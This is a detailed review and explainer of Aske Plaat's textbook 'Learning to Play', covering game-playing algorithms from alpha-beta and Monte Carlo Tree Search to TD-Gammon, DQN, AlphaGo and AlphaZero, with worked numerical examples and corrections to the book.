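# Aske Plaat's Learning to Play: Reinforcement Learning and Games

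## What is the book about, and why does it study intelligence through games?

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by acting and adjusting to the rewards that follow, without anyone labelling each action right or wrong. *Learning to Play: Reinforcement Learning and Games* is a graduate textbook by Aske Plaat that explains the methods of reinforcement learning through board games, especially chess and Go. Springer published it as an e-book on 21 November 2020, in hardcover the next day, and in softcover on 22 November 2021. Plaat also keeps a free pre-print, dated August 2020, on Leiden University's website. The book appeared on arXiv, the open archive for research papers, on 12 October 2026. In that version, the survey of landmark programs still ends with the poker and StarCraft players of about 2018.

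Plaat is professor of data science at Leiden University and, according to its staff page *Aske Plaat*, heads the Reinforcement Learning Group there. His doctoral thesis, *Research Re: search & Re-search* (Erasmus University Rotterdam, 1996), dealt with efficient search in programs that play games such as chess and checkers.

### The match in Seoul

Plaat begins with 15 March 2016, the last day of a five-game Go match in Seoul. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, 4–1. (Chapter 2 mistakenly dates the match to May.) Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and specialists had expected to wait at least another decade for one of grandmaster strength.

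People remember AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which many commentators took for a mistake. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that the engineers afterwards estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Lee thought for twelve to fifteen minutes (accounts differ), went on to lose, and told the press he was speechless. He won the fourth game. A year later AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

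Humans have not caught up since. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, ranked first in the world, beat the Go program KataGo 2–1, but he received a two-stone handicap. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), this put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with a 99% chance of winning (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

Prompted by the Seoul match, Plaat asks which machine learning methods let programs play chess and Go better than the strongest humans. He answers with four families of technique (heuristic planning, adaptive sampling, deep reinforcement learning and self-play) and treats AlphaGo as the culmination of decades of work on all of them. Dean reaches much the same view from the classroom, describing AlphaGo as fairly standard pieces put together at very large scale with careful engineering. If that is right, a reader can understand the whole by learning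 the pieces one at a time, which is how Plaat has organized the book.

Plaat also claims in the preface that the book is unusual, because most textbooks on reinforcement learning take the perspective of a single agent, such as a robot looking for a path. The robot's world may be unpredictable, but it contains no opponent. In a board game, the opponent picks the most damaging reply, so a move is only as good as the best answer to it. The opponent can also be a copy of the program, in which case only computing power limits the number of training games.

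The claim is fair for the chapters on planning and self-play, but less so for chapters 3 and 6. The main exercise in chapter 3 has a taxi carrying passengers around a five-by-five grid with no opponent, and the best-known algorithm in chapter 6 became famous for playing Atari video games.

### The route through eight chapters

The first two chapters give background, the third introduces the mathematics, and the eighth reflects on artificial and human intelligence. Chapters four to seven each cover one family of methods, and Plaat compares these families on three tasks that a game program must do. It must select which move to examine next, evaluate the position wherever it stops looking ahead, and back up the results, which means carrying them from later positions to the one on the board.

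| Chapter | Method | Selection | Backup | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Heuristic planning | Alpha-beta | left to right | minimax | rule of thumb |
| 5. Adaptive sampling | Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) | adaptive | average | sampling |
| 6. Function approximation | Deep Q-network (DQN) | – | – | generalisation |
| 7. Self-play | Self-play | adaptive | average | generalisation |

Alpha-beta is a more efficient form of minimax, a look-ahead search that assumes each side picks its best move. It searches moves in a fixed order, skips those that cannot change the result, and scores the positions where the search stops with a rule such as counting pieces. MCTS searches more heavily the moves that have gone well so far, evaluates a position by playing it out to the end, and averages the outcomes. A DQN is a neural network that has learned from many examples and generalises to positions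 it has not seen. It has dashes in two columns because a network on its own evaluates positions but does not look ahead. The self-play programs of chapter 7 use selection and backup from MCTS and evaluate positions with neural networks.

Plaat also presents the sequence as a history of surprises. Researchers trained on minimax, including Plaat himself, assumed that a program must try every move, because a harmless-looking move can lead to a deep attack. Then in 2006 MCTS deliberately left moves out and played Go much better than minimax had. Neural networks were considered too slow and too inaccurate for games, and the master's theses of several stubborn students had "sadly confirmed" this. In 2013, however, a neural network learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

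### The case for games

In chapter 2, Plaat asks what intelligence is and then, like most researchers in the field, replaces that question with an easier one, whether a machine behaves intelligently. Alan Turing proposed the classic version of this approach in 1950. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Plaat objects that the test rewards resemblance to people rather than intelligence. Eliza, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, mostly reflected its users' phrases back to them, yet some users believed they were talking to a person. The program that won the first Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test competition, in 1991 misled judges partly by imitating typing errors. A superb chess machine might do better on the test if it blundered occasionally, because such strong play would reveal that it was a machine.

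Games offer a test without that flaw. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists favour because it breeds fast and allows many experiments. Chess is similarly convenient to study because its rules fix which actions are possible and when the game is over. Cooking a meal or falling in love has no such rules. The result of a chess game is also beyond dispute, so progress is easy to measure. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, converts a player's results against others into a number: about 800 for a beginner at chess, 1600 for a middling player and 2400 for a professional.

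A game can have clear rules and still be hard. Plaat concentrates on zero-sum perfect-information games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides see the whole position. He puts the number of legal positions at roughly 10¹⁸ for checkers, 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. Dean instead counts lines of play in Go. With about 150 moves in a game and some 250 choices at each, they form a tree of around 10³⁶⁰ nodes.

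Geneticists study the fruit fly because they expect much of what they find to hold for other species. The corresponding hope for chess is that playing it well draws on reasoning in general, which Plaat calls an assumption. His account of Go is evidence against the strong version of that assumption. The designs that had beaten champions at chess and checkers produced only amateur play at Go, so researchers had to find new methods. What they had learned from chess was to a fair extent about chess. But Go forced them to invent sampling and learning methods that were less tied to one game, which is a better argument for studying a series of games than for studying any single one.

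Plaat also links the methods to two kinds of human thought described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: system 1, which is fast, approximate and intuitive, and system 2, which is slow, exact and deliberate. Plaat pairs system 1 with learning, the speciality of the "connectionist" school that builds neural networks, and system 2 with planning, which grew out of the "symbolic" school and its roots in logic. AlphaGo needed both learning and planning. The pairing is a good way to remember what each method is for, but it is weak as psychology. Plaat claims only a crude similarity and says nobody knows how close it is. The pairing doesn't fit all of the book's own examples either. The evaluation function of a traditional chess program is fast and approximate, like system 1, but people wrote most such functions by hand instead of having a program learn them.

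Plaat admits that studying intelligence through games has serious limits, since a program that plays Go well can do nothing else. He argues that people easily forget this because they treat machines as if they were human. A person who plays world-class chess must be very clever and is probably good at other things too, so people assume the same of a machine that plays that well. Chess masters are also specialized, but they can still cook and read a newspaper. Plaat's remark that machine intelligence is "almost always highly specialized" is dated now that general-purpose language models do many kinds of work. It remains true of AlphaGo and KataGo, whose victories at Go don't show that they are intelligent in other ways.

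### Positions, moves and values

Chapter 3 defines the terms that the rest of the book uses. An agent (the player) acts in an environment (the board and its rules). Plaat calls a position a state, a move an action, and the score of a finished game a reward, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. A policy, written π, gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The value function V(s) gives the expected final result from state s if the player follows the policy. Q(s, a) gives the expected result of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The Q in DQN refers to this function.

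The formal model behind these terms is the Markov decision process, a set of five things (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S, the states, including the one at the start;
- A, the actions open to the agent in each state;
- P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state;
- R, the reward for each such step;
- γ (gamma), a discount factor between 0 and 1 that says how much future rewards count against present ones.

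In the taxi exercise, Plaat sets the discount factor γ to 0.7, so a reward of 20 for delivering a passenger, discounted over five steps, is worth only about 3.4. In chess and Go, γ is 1 because a win after 200 moves counts as much as a win after 20. The transition probability P is also 1 because a move leads to exactly one new position. The Markov condition requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the game got there. Plaat notes that real chess and Go break this condition because their rules against repetition depend on earlier positions. The usual fix is to include the relevant history in the state.

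The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′)

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the values of the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. In chess and Go, γ and P equal 1 and there is no reward until the game ends, so the value of a position is the value of the position that the chosen move leads to. The equation then becomes a rule for copying results backwards from the end of the game. Plaat calls this a backup.

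One thing is still missing, because the equation contains a single policy and no opponent. Plaat brings the opponent in through the game tree, the diagram of all positions that can follow from the present one. Where the player is to move, the value is the maximum over the next positions; where the opponent is to move, it is the minimum. His example is Tic Tac Toe, and a position with three empty squares is enough to show the whole calculation. Here X is to move, and the letters a, b and c mark the empty squares:

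| X | a | O |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| **b** | **O** | **X** |
| **c** | **X** | **O** |

X has three moves and O has two replies to each. After that at most one square remains, so the game can end in only six ways.

| X plays | Results after O's replies | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | O at b: 0; O at c: −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| b | O at a: +1; O at c: −1 | −1 | 0 |
| c | O at a: +1; O at b: 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

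If X leaves c open, O takes it and completes the diagonal. So a and b are both worth −1, while c is worth 0, and the maximum of the three makes the position a draw. The best policy is to play c. (Plaat describes an optimal policy as one that leads to a win for the first player, but from this position no policy can force one; the best obtainable result is the safer definition.)

The final column shows the values a program gets by taking plain averages over O's replies. The program still prefers c, but it rates b as an even chance when b loses to any competent opponent. MCTS also averages, but it reduces the error by giving more samples to the replies that turn out well for O, which pulls the average down towards the minimum.

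All the information in this example came from the six final positions. This is typical of games, and it creates the credit assignment problem. A player who loses after 60 moves learns that something went wrong, but not which move caused the loss. In Tic Tac Toe, a program can solve this problem by working back from every possible ending and storing the value of each position in a table. Chess has 10⁴⁷ positions and Go has even more, too many to store in a table, so a program has to estimate most of the values it needs.

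## How does the book explain planning, from checkers and chess to Monte Carlo Tree Search?

Chess and checkers programs have traditionally made those estimates with two functions. A search function looks ahead through moves and replies to some depth, and an evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. Plaat recalls wondering, when he worked on such programs for his thesis, whether intelligence could be so simple. Claude Shannon and Alan Turing proposed the design around 1950. In 1952 Turing tried to run a chess program on a Ferranti Mark 1, failed, and executed it by hand instead, taking about half an hour per move.

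Neither function is much use alone. Plaat calculates that a full search of chess would take 3 × 10³⁰ years at a nanosecond per position. An evaluation function that counts pieces is fast, but it misses the fact that the queen is about to fall. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

h(s) = c₁ × f₁(s) + c₂ × f₂(s) + … + cₙ × fₙ(s)

Each f measures one feature of the position s, such as material (who has more and better pieces), mobility (who has more legal moves) or the safety of the king. Each c is the weight of that feature. Suppose a programmer gives 100 points for an extra pawn and 5 for each extra legal move. A side that is one pawn ahead but has ten fewer moves than its opponent then scores 100 − 50 = +50. The features come from knowledge of one game, so a checkers program cannot use a value for the chess queen.

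### Samuel's program, Chinook and Deep Blue

Arthur Samuel started on a checkers program for the IBM 701 in 1949. It was among the first programs to learn, adjusting the weights in its evaluation function according to the outcome of the search, and by the 1970s it had reached amateur level. Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer began in 1989, played much better, using a handmade evaluation function and a database of the correct result for every position with eight or fewer pieces. When a search reached one of those positions, the program did not need to estimate its value.

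Chinook could still miss losses that lay beyond its search depth. In 1990 it made a mistake on the tenth move of a game against Marion Tinsley, who lost only seven games in a 45-year career. Tinsley immediately said that Schaeffer would regret the move, but Chinook's search did not find the loss until move 36. Chinook became man–machine world champion in 1994, and in 2007 Schaeffer's team used it to prove that checkers is a draw with perfect play.

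Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, had the same two functions on a larger scale. Its 480 special chips evaluated 200 million positions a second. Plaat points out that the team had first tuned the weights on a database of master games, so machine learning deserves some of the credit that the press gave to brute force.

Plaat also writes that Deep Blue typically looked 6–8 moves ahead, and explains in a footnote that he counts each side's moves separately. That is hard to believe, because at 200 million positions a second and three minutes a move, Deep Blue could search 36 billion positions. With about 35 legal moves per position, that is enough to search every line six moves deep. The figure makes more sense as 6–8 moves by each side, which a program can reach only by skipping most of the tree.

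### Alpha-beta on nine positions

Plaat's minimax example is small enough to check by hand. The player has three moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function has already scored the nine resulting positions, the "leaves" of the tree.

| Move | Scores after the three replies | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Second | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

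As in the Tic Tac Toe example, the tree's value is the highest of the minimums, which is 2, from the second move. Minimax scores all nine leaves to find this value. With w moves in every position and a depth of d, it would have to score w^d leaves.

Alpha-beta tracks two numbers to decide which leaves it can skip. Alpha is the minimum score the player can already guarantee, and beta is the maximum score the opponent can already hold the player to. Once alpha is at least as high as beta, the algorithm skips the remaining replies.

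Working through the table in order, alpha-beta scores the whole first row and sets alpha to 1. It must also score the whole second row, which raises alpha to 2. The first leaf in the third row is 1, so the opponent can hold that move to 1 or less. The player already has a move worth 2, so alpha-beta skips the 6 and the 5, having scored seven leaves in total.

A better move order reduces the number of leaves scored to five. If the second move is searched first, its three leaves set alpha to 2, and a single reply worth 1 then rules out each of the other two moves. With a bad order, alpha-beta scores all nine leaves, just as minimax does.

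### The smallest tree that proves a value

No algorithm can examine fewer than five leaves here, because a proof that the tree is worth 2 has two parts. To show that the player can get at least 2, it needs one move and every reply to it (the leaves 3, 4 and 2). To show that the player can't get more than 2, it needs every move and one good reply to each (the leaves 2, 1 and 1). Both parts use the 2 in the second row, so the total is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

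The same reasoning works at any depth. In the first part, the number of leaves grows by a factor of w each time the opponent moves and stays the same when the player moves. In the second part it is the other way round. If the player moves first, the two parts have w^⌊d/2⌋ and w^⌈d/2⌉ leaves, where the brackets mean that d/2 is rounded down or up. They share one leaf, at the end of the best line of play, so the smallest proof has

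w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 leaves.

Plaat credits this minimal tree to Knuth and Moore, who introduced it as the best case of alpha-beta. For w = 10 and d = 6, it has 1,999 leaves, compared with a million in the full tree. Plaat rounds the 1,999 to a thousand, the square root of a million. At even depths, the square root is too low by a factor of about two, a small error compared with the reduction from a million. At odd depths, the error is larger, about a factor of six for chess.

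In the best case, alpha-beta roughly halves the exponent, so a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same effort. The thesis describes a chess machine that scores a million positions a second, so it can score 180 million in the three minutes it has for each move. Minimax could finish a search to depth 5 (53 million leaves) but not depth 6 (1.8 billion). Alpha-beta at its best could finish depth 10 (about 105 million leaves).

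The formula assumes that every position has the same number of moves and that no position comes up twice, but neither is true in real games. Plaat found that in chess, checkers and Othello the smallest proof was significantly smaller than alpha-beta's best case, which left more room for improvement than most researchers had thought.

### Better ordering, and MTD(f)

The best case also requires the best move to come first everywhere, and a program that already had the best moves would have no need to search. Much of section 4.3 is about guessing them. Iterative deepening searches to depth 1, then to depth 2, and so on until time runs out. A transposition table stores each position with its score and best move, so that the program need not search it again when it arises by another route. (In chess, d4 d5 c4 and c4 d5 d4 lead to the same position.)

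The two work best together, because the program can begin each search with the best moves from the previous one. Plaat calls the extra work of the shallow searches negligible. They add about 3% for minimax in chess. They add more for alpha-beta, because its tree grows more slowly, but the better move ordering makes up for it. In strong programs, the first move searched is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

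Other additions are rules of thumb that many programs use, such as trying captures first, or "killer moves" that worked in similar positions. Section 4.4 covers the weaknesses of searching to a fixed depth. For example, counting the pieces halfway through an exchange of queens is misleading, so quiescence search continues past the limit while captures or threats are pending.

Plaat's own contribution is MTD(f). Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1995), in *A Minimax Algorithm Better than Alpha-Beta?*, replaced the search for an exact value with a series of cheaper searches, each of which only establishes whether the value reaches a given number. A first guess of 3 for the nine-leaf tree shows how it works:

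- Is the tree worth at least 3? The first row fails at its second leaf, the second row at its third and the third row at its first. The tree is therefore worth at most 2.
- Is it worth at least 2? The scores of the second row, already in the transposition table, show that it is.

The value is 2, and the program has scored six leaves, one fewer than ordinary alpha-beta. In practice, the first guess comes from the previous round of iterative deepening.

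Plaat and colleagues compared MTD(f) with Aspiration NegaScout, the variant of alpha-beta that most strong programs used. MTD(f) evaluated 5–10% fewer leaves. It was about 5% faster in Chinook and the Othello program Keyano, and 9–13% faster in the chess program Phoenix. They warned that such small differences depend on the program and on the quality of the first guess. MTD(f) has not replaced its rivals. Stockfish, the leading chess program, uses principal variation search, from the same family as NegaScout.

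### How Stockfish evaluates positions

Plaat refers readers to Stockfish's source code to see how extensive an evaluation function can become. He describes the function as having "manually designed features and manually tuned weights". This was true when he finished the preface in April 2020 but out of date by the time the book appeared in November.

Stockfish's developers added a neural network on 6 August 2020, switched off by default, according to *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Stockfish 12, released in September, had the network switched on. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reported an estimated gain of about 130 Elo points over version 11. A typical chess move affects only part of the network, so the program can update the score without recalculating everything. This makes the network fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor.

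Stockfish kept the handmade function as an option until August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker, according to *SF wiki exploration*, which quotes Stockfish's documentation. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

The current version is Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. It has one network, trained on hundreds of billions of positions, after the developers dropped a second, smaller one. Its predecessor, Stockfish 18, could already search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, more than twice as many as Deep Blue. Chapter 4 is therefore still a good guide to how the strongest chess program searches, but its account of evaluation is out of date.

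### Why Go needed something else

Both functions worked poorly in Go. With about 250 moves per position, looking four moves ahead produces 3.9 billion leaves, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Programs such as GNU Go therefore considered only a few plausible moves and too often left out good ones.

For Go programs, evaluating positions was probably a bigger problem than the number of possible moves. Players win at Go by surrounding territory, and a stone can influence the game long after it is placed. To estimate territory, a program had to work out which groups of stones would survive, which took far longer than counting pieces. Shogi, or Japanese chess, supports this explanation because it has around 92 moves per position, well over twice as many as chess, yet chess methods often work there because material and mobility are still good guides.

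The solution was to replace the evaluation function with sampling. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program for Go on a small 9×9 board that finished each game with random moves, many times over, and averaged the results for each first move. It contained no knowledge of strategy and still played better than chance. Most specialists considered it a curiosity. Then in 2006 Rémi Coulom combined such random games, or playouts, with a growing tree to make MCTS, which repeats four steps:

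1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position with untried moves.
2. **Expansion.** It adds one of those moves to the tree.
3. **Playout.** It plays on from there to the end of the game, originally with random moves.
4. **Backpropagation.** It goes back up the same path, adding one visit to every position and, if the playout was a win, one win.

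After perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. Win rate is less reliable because a high rate may come from only a few playouts.

Selection is the difficult step. If the program followed only the moves with the best results, it could miss a good one that had lost its first few playouts by bad luck. Gamblers face the same problem with a row of slot machines whose odds they don't know. The UCT rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári derived from the theory of that problem in 2006, selects the move j with the highest value of

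UCT(j) = wⱼ / nⱼ + Cₚ × √(ln n / nⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the number of wins for move j, nⱼ the number of visits to it and n the number of visits to the position before it. The first term is the win rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few visits, scaled by the constant Cₚ. Suppose Cₚ is 1 and a position has had 100 visits, 70 of which went on to move A and 30 to move B.

| Move | Wins / visits | Win rate | Bonus | UCT |
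|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 / 70 | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.856 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.892 |

The program selects B, although A has won more often. If B then loses two playouts in a row, its value drops to 0.849, A's value rises slightly to 0.857, and the program goes back to A. With Cₚ at 0.1, another common setting, it would have chosen A from the start.

When time is short, MCTS does better with a lower Cₚ, which favors options that already look good. Plaat cites experiments in which Kuipers and colleagues used MCTS to simplify a large polynomial. The best Cₚ was around 0.4 with 300 rounds and between 0.7 and 1.2 with 3,000.

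Plaat describes the change as one from exponential to polynomial complexity, from w^d to d. This understates the work MCTS does, since d measures only the work in a single playout and a program needs thousands of them. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the values eventually converge to those of minimax, but the proof doesn't show how good they are after three minutes. In chess, checkers and Othello, where one capture can decide the game, alpha-beta with a good evaluation function remained stronger than MCTS.

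Plaat reports that two Go programs, Coulom's Crazy Stone and its rival MoGo, by Sylvain Gelly and colleagues, succeeded immediately, and that MCTS programs became very strong on the 9×9 board. He calls their level there "master" in one place and MoGo's "grandmaster" in another. MoGo brought some knowledge of Go back into its random playouts by using a database of 3×3 patterns with good replies.

On the full 19×19 board, programs rose from about 10 kyu (a casual player) to 2–3 dan (a strong amateur) within a few years. They then stalled at 4–5 dan despite many attempts to improve the selection rule and the playouts.

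## How does the book explain learning and self-play, from backgammon to AlphaZero?

Go programs had stalled largely because they judged positions badly, whether they used handwritten rules or random playouts. In chapters 6 and 7, Plaat turns to neural networks that learn to judge positions. Their first major success came in backgammon, fourteen years before MCTS.

Gerald Tesauro's program Neurogammon learned from 400 games that Tesauro had played, and reached the level of an intermediate human player. Its successor, TD-Gammon, started with random weights and learned by playing against itself.

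### TD-Gammon

TD stands for temporal difference. After each move, the program compares its estimate for the old position with its estimate for the new one, and shifts the old estimate towards the new:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [R′ + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. R′ is the reward for the move, and γ is the discount factor from the Bellman equation. Suppose the program rates a position at 0.5 and the next one at 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, no reward and no discount (γ = 1), the new estimate for the first position is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52. A small correction is sensible because the 0.7 is also an estimate, and a lucky roll of the dice may have produced it.

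This update uses only the state that actually came next, whereas the Bellman equation requires the probability of every possible next state. Over many games, the final results come to influence the estimated values of earlier positions. Backgammon has too many positions to store a value for each, so TD-Gammon adjusted the weights of its network, which also changed its estimates for similar positions.

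The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached about the level of Neurogammon by learning only from self-play, with the raw board as input. According to Plaat, it reached world-class level in 1992 after Tesauro added a simple search. Elsewhere Plaat also credits features designed by experts, so the search may not explain all of the improvement.

After the success in backgammon, attempts to repeat it in checkers and Go failed. Many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push a program into positions it would not have chosen.

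### Steadying the deep Q-network

Q-learning applies the same kind of update to Q(s, a), the value of an action. Its target uses the value of the best next action, even when the program takes a different one to explore. The method works well with a small table of values but can fail badly with a neural network.

Chapter 6 attributes unstable training in deep Q-learning to a combination of three features that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the "deadly triad". A network shares its weights between states, so raising the value of one state also raises the values of similar ones. Q-learning bootstraps, meaning that it corrects estimates using other estimates. It is also off-policy, because it learns about one policy while the program follows another. In an Atari game, raising the value of one screen can also raise the value of the next, nearly identical screen. The program uses that second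 value to update the first, so both can keep rising without limit. Because consecutive screens are similar, the network may also learn a lot about one part of a game and forget the rest.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013, reads the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and gives a value for each joystick action. Two changes made its training stable enough to work:

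- A replay buffer stores past steps, typically the last million, and the network trains on a random sample of them. This breaks up the runs of similar screens.
- A second, frozen copy of the network supplies the targets. The program refreshes this copy only at intervals, so an update no longer shifts its own target immediately.

Plaat finds it curious that the buffer helps, since learning from old moves makes the training more off-policy. Training could still diverge, but in practice the network learned. In 2013 it beat an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but fell far short at Space Invaders. Plaat says in one place that the 2015 version equalled humans at 49 games and in another, more accurately, at 29 of 49. It did worst at games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can go a long time without reward.

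### AlphaGo's three networks

Atari games mostly reward quick reactions. Go also needs look-ahead, and AlphaGo got it by putting neural networks inside MCTS.

| Network | Learned from | Job during a game |
|---|---|---|
| Slow policy | human games | suggests moves for the search |
| Fast policy | human games | plays positions out to the end |
| Value | self-play games | estimates who will win |

After training on 28 million positions, AlphaGo's slow policy network predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The fast one was right only 24% of the time, but it took two microseconds, 1,500 times faster. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a fast playout.

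After training the slow policy network on human games, DeepMind trained a copy of it through self-play for a day, against a pool of opponents. The improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong MCTS program, without using any search. The version that had learned only from human games won 11%.

According to Appendix B, AlphaGo's search was guided by the weaker network rather than the one improved through self-play, possibly because the weaker network suggested a wider range of moves. Self-play's main contribution was therefore the value network, which learned from 30 million self-play positions. Chapter 7 gives the impression that the improved network guided the search.

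### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, used no human games. It had a single network with two outputs for any position s: a probability p for each move, and a value v between −1 and +1 for the expected result. Training repeated a loop:

1. From the current position, MCTS runs 1,600 simulations. The network suggests moves and evaluates new positions, so there are no playouts. Each move's share of the visits becomes its search probability, π.
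2. The program picks a move according to π, then searches again for the other side, and so on to the end of the game. It stores every position with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the side to move went on to win and −1 if it lost.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
4. The new network guides the search in the next round of games.

The loop works because π is usually better than p, the network's first guess, which involves no look-ahead. The search produces π by testing that guess against possible replies. By imitating π, the network learns to suggest immediately what previously took 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from a better guess. The game results provide reliable feedback because the rules determine who won, even when two beginners play almost at random.

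The network guides the search through a modified selection rule, P-UCT:

P-UCT(a) = wₐ / nₐ + Cₚ × p(a) × √n / (1 + nₐ)

The visit counts nₐ and n are the same as in UCT, but wₐ now adds up the network's value estimates instead of wins, and the bonus depends on p(a). With Cₚ at 1 and 100 visits to the position, an untried move gets a bonus of 1.0 if the network gives it a 10% chance, but only 0.1 if the network gives it 1%. Plain UCT must try every move at least once, which takes a lot of computation in a game with 250 possible moves. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search to avoid missing good moves altogether.

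Plaat takes AlphaGo's exploration constant, a Cₚ of 5, as a sign that it explored much more than earlier Go programs, which used values below 0.75. These values are hard to compare because AlphaGo's P-UCT formula multiplies the constant by the move's probability. For a move with a probability of 10%, 5 becomes 0.5.

Step 3 minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

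The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, which counts as 1, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term compares the search's move probabilities with the network's. If the search gave two moves 80% and 20% and the network gave them 50% each, the term is 0.69. It would fall to its minimum of 0.50 if the network matched the search. The third term penalises large weights θ, which discourages the network from memorising its examples, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty.

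AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each round and 4.9 million in three days. A new network took over only if it won at least 55% of its games against the best one so far. (Section 7.1 gives the network 19 hidden layers. Appendix B explains that these were 19 blocks of two layers each, so that the smaller version had 39 layers before the two outputs.)

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that it beat that version 100–0 after three days. The abstract record of Silver and colleagues' *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the same score and puts the number of training games at about five million. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while its predecessor had used 48.

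Even after training, the network's rating dropped by about 2,000 Elo points when it played without MCTS look-ahead. A player rated that far below its opponent can expect to win about one game in 100,000.

### Self-play as a curriculum

Plaat also calls minimax a kind of self-play, since it uses the same rule to choose moves for both sides. But minimax does this only to find one move, and its evaluation function is no better afterwards. AlphaGo Zero, like Tesauro's earlier program, plays complete games against itself and changes its evaluation function as a result. Chapter 7 is concerned with this second kind of self-play.

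Plaat attributes the speed of AlphaGo Zero's training to the curriculum that self-play creates. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it starts with easy problems and meets harder ones as it improves, whereas a beginner who studies only master games has to tackle expert play all at once. The usual obstacle to teaching a network with a curriculum is sorting the examples by difficulty, and self-play does this automatically.

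Plaat reconciles this with chapter 6, where similar examples in a row were the problem, by saying that examples should vary within each round and get harder from one round to the next. AlphaGo Zero gets the variety by drawing its training positions at random from the last 500,000 games.

The curriculum is a plausible explanation, and Plaat cites theoretical work by Weinshall and colleagues which found that a curriculum speeds up learning. But he relies on a comparison between months of training for AlphaGo and days for AlphaGo Zero, which doesn't isolate the curriculum's effect. AlphaGo Zero also had a better type of network, which added over 600 Elo points, and combined the policy and value networks, which added another 600.

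Plaat goes further and writes that computers now learn Go faster than humans, in days instead of years. This is true in elapsed time, but a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games. In chapter 8, Plaat acknowledges that the number of examples programs need is one of the field's two main challenges.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applies almost the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the changes. The network predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. AlphaZero does not use the symmetry of the Go board to create extra training examples. It updates one network continually, without the 55% test, and uses the same settings for all three games, apart from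 the amount of random noise. It also uses only 800 simulations per move in training.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 to train the networks. Each then played 100 games at one minute a move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million |
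| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million |

Chapter 7 omits a qualification to the Go result. AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Silver and colleagues say in a footnote that DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer and did not repeat that effort with AlphaZero.

Accounts also differ on the conditions Stockfish played under. In the 2017 match, it had one gigabyte of memory for its transposition table. Plaat describes the later published match, where it had 32 gigabytes, three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move.

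AlphaZero's success surprised specialists because MCTS had always been much weaker than alpha-beta in chess. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that MCTS suits neural networks because it averages their evaluations over many positions, so errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax can carry the worst error up the tree. That doesn't rule out combining neural networks with alpha-beta, since Stockfish later became stronger by doing so.

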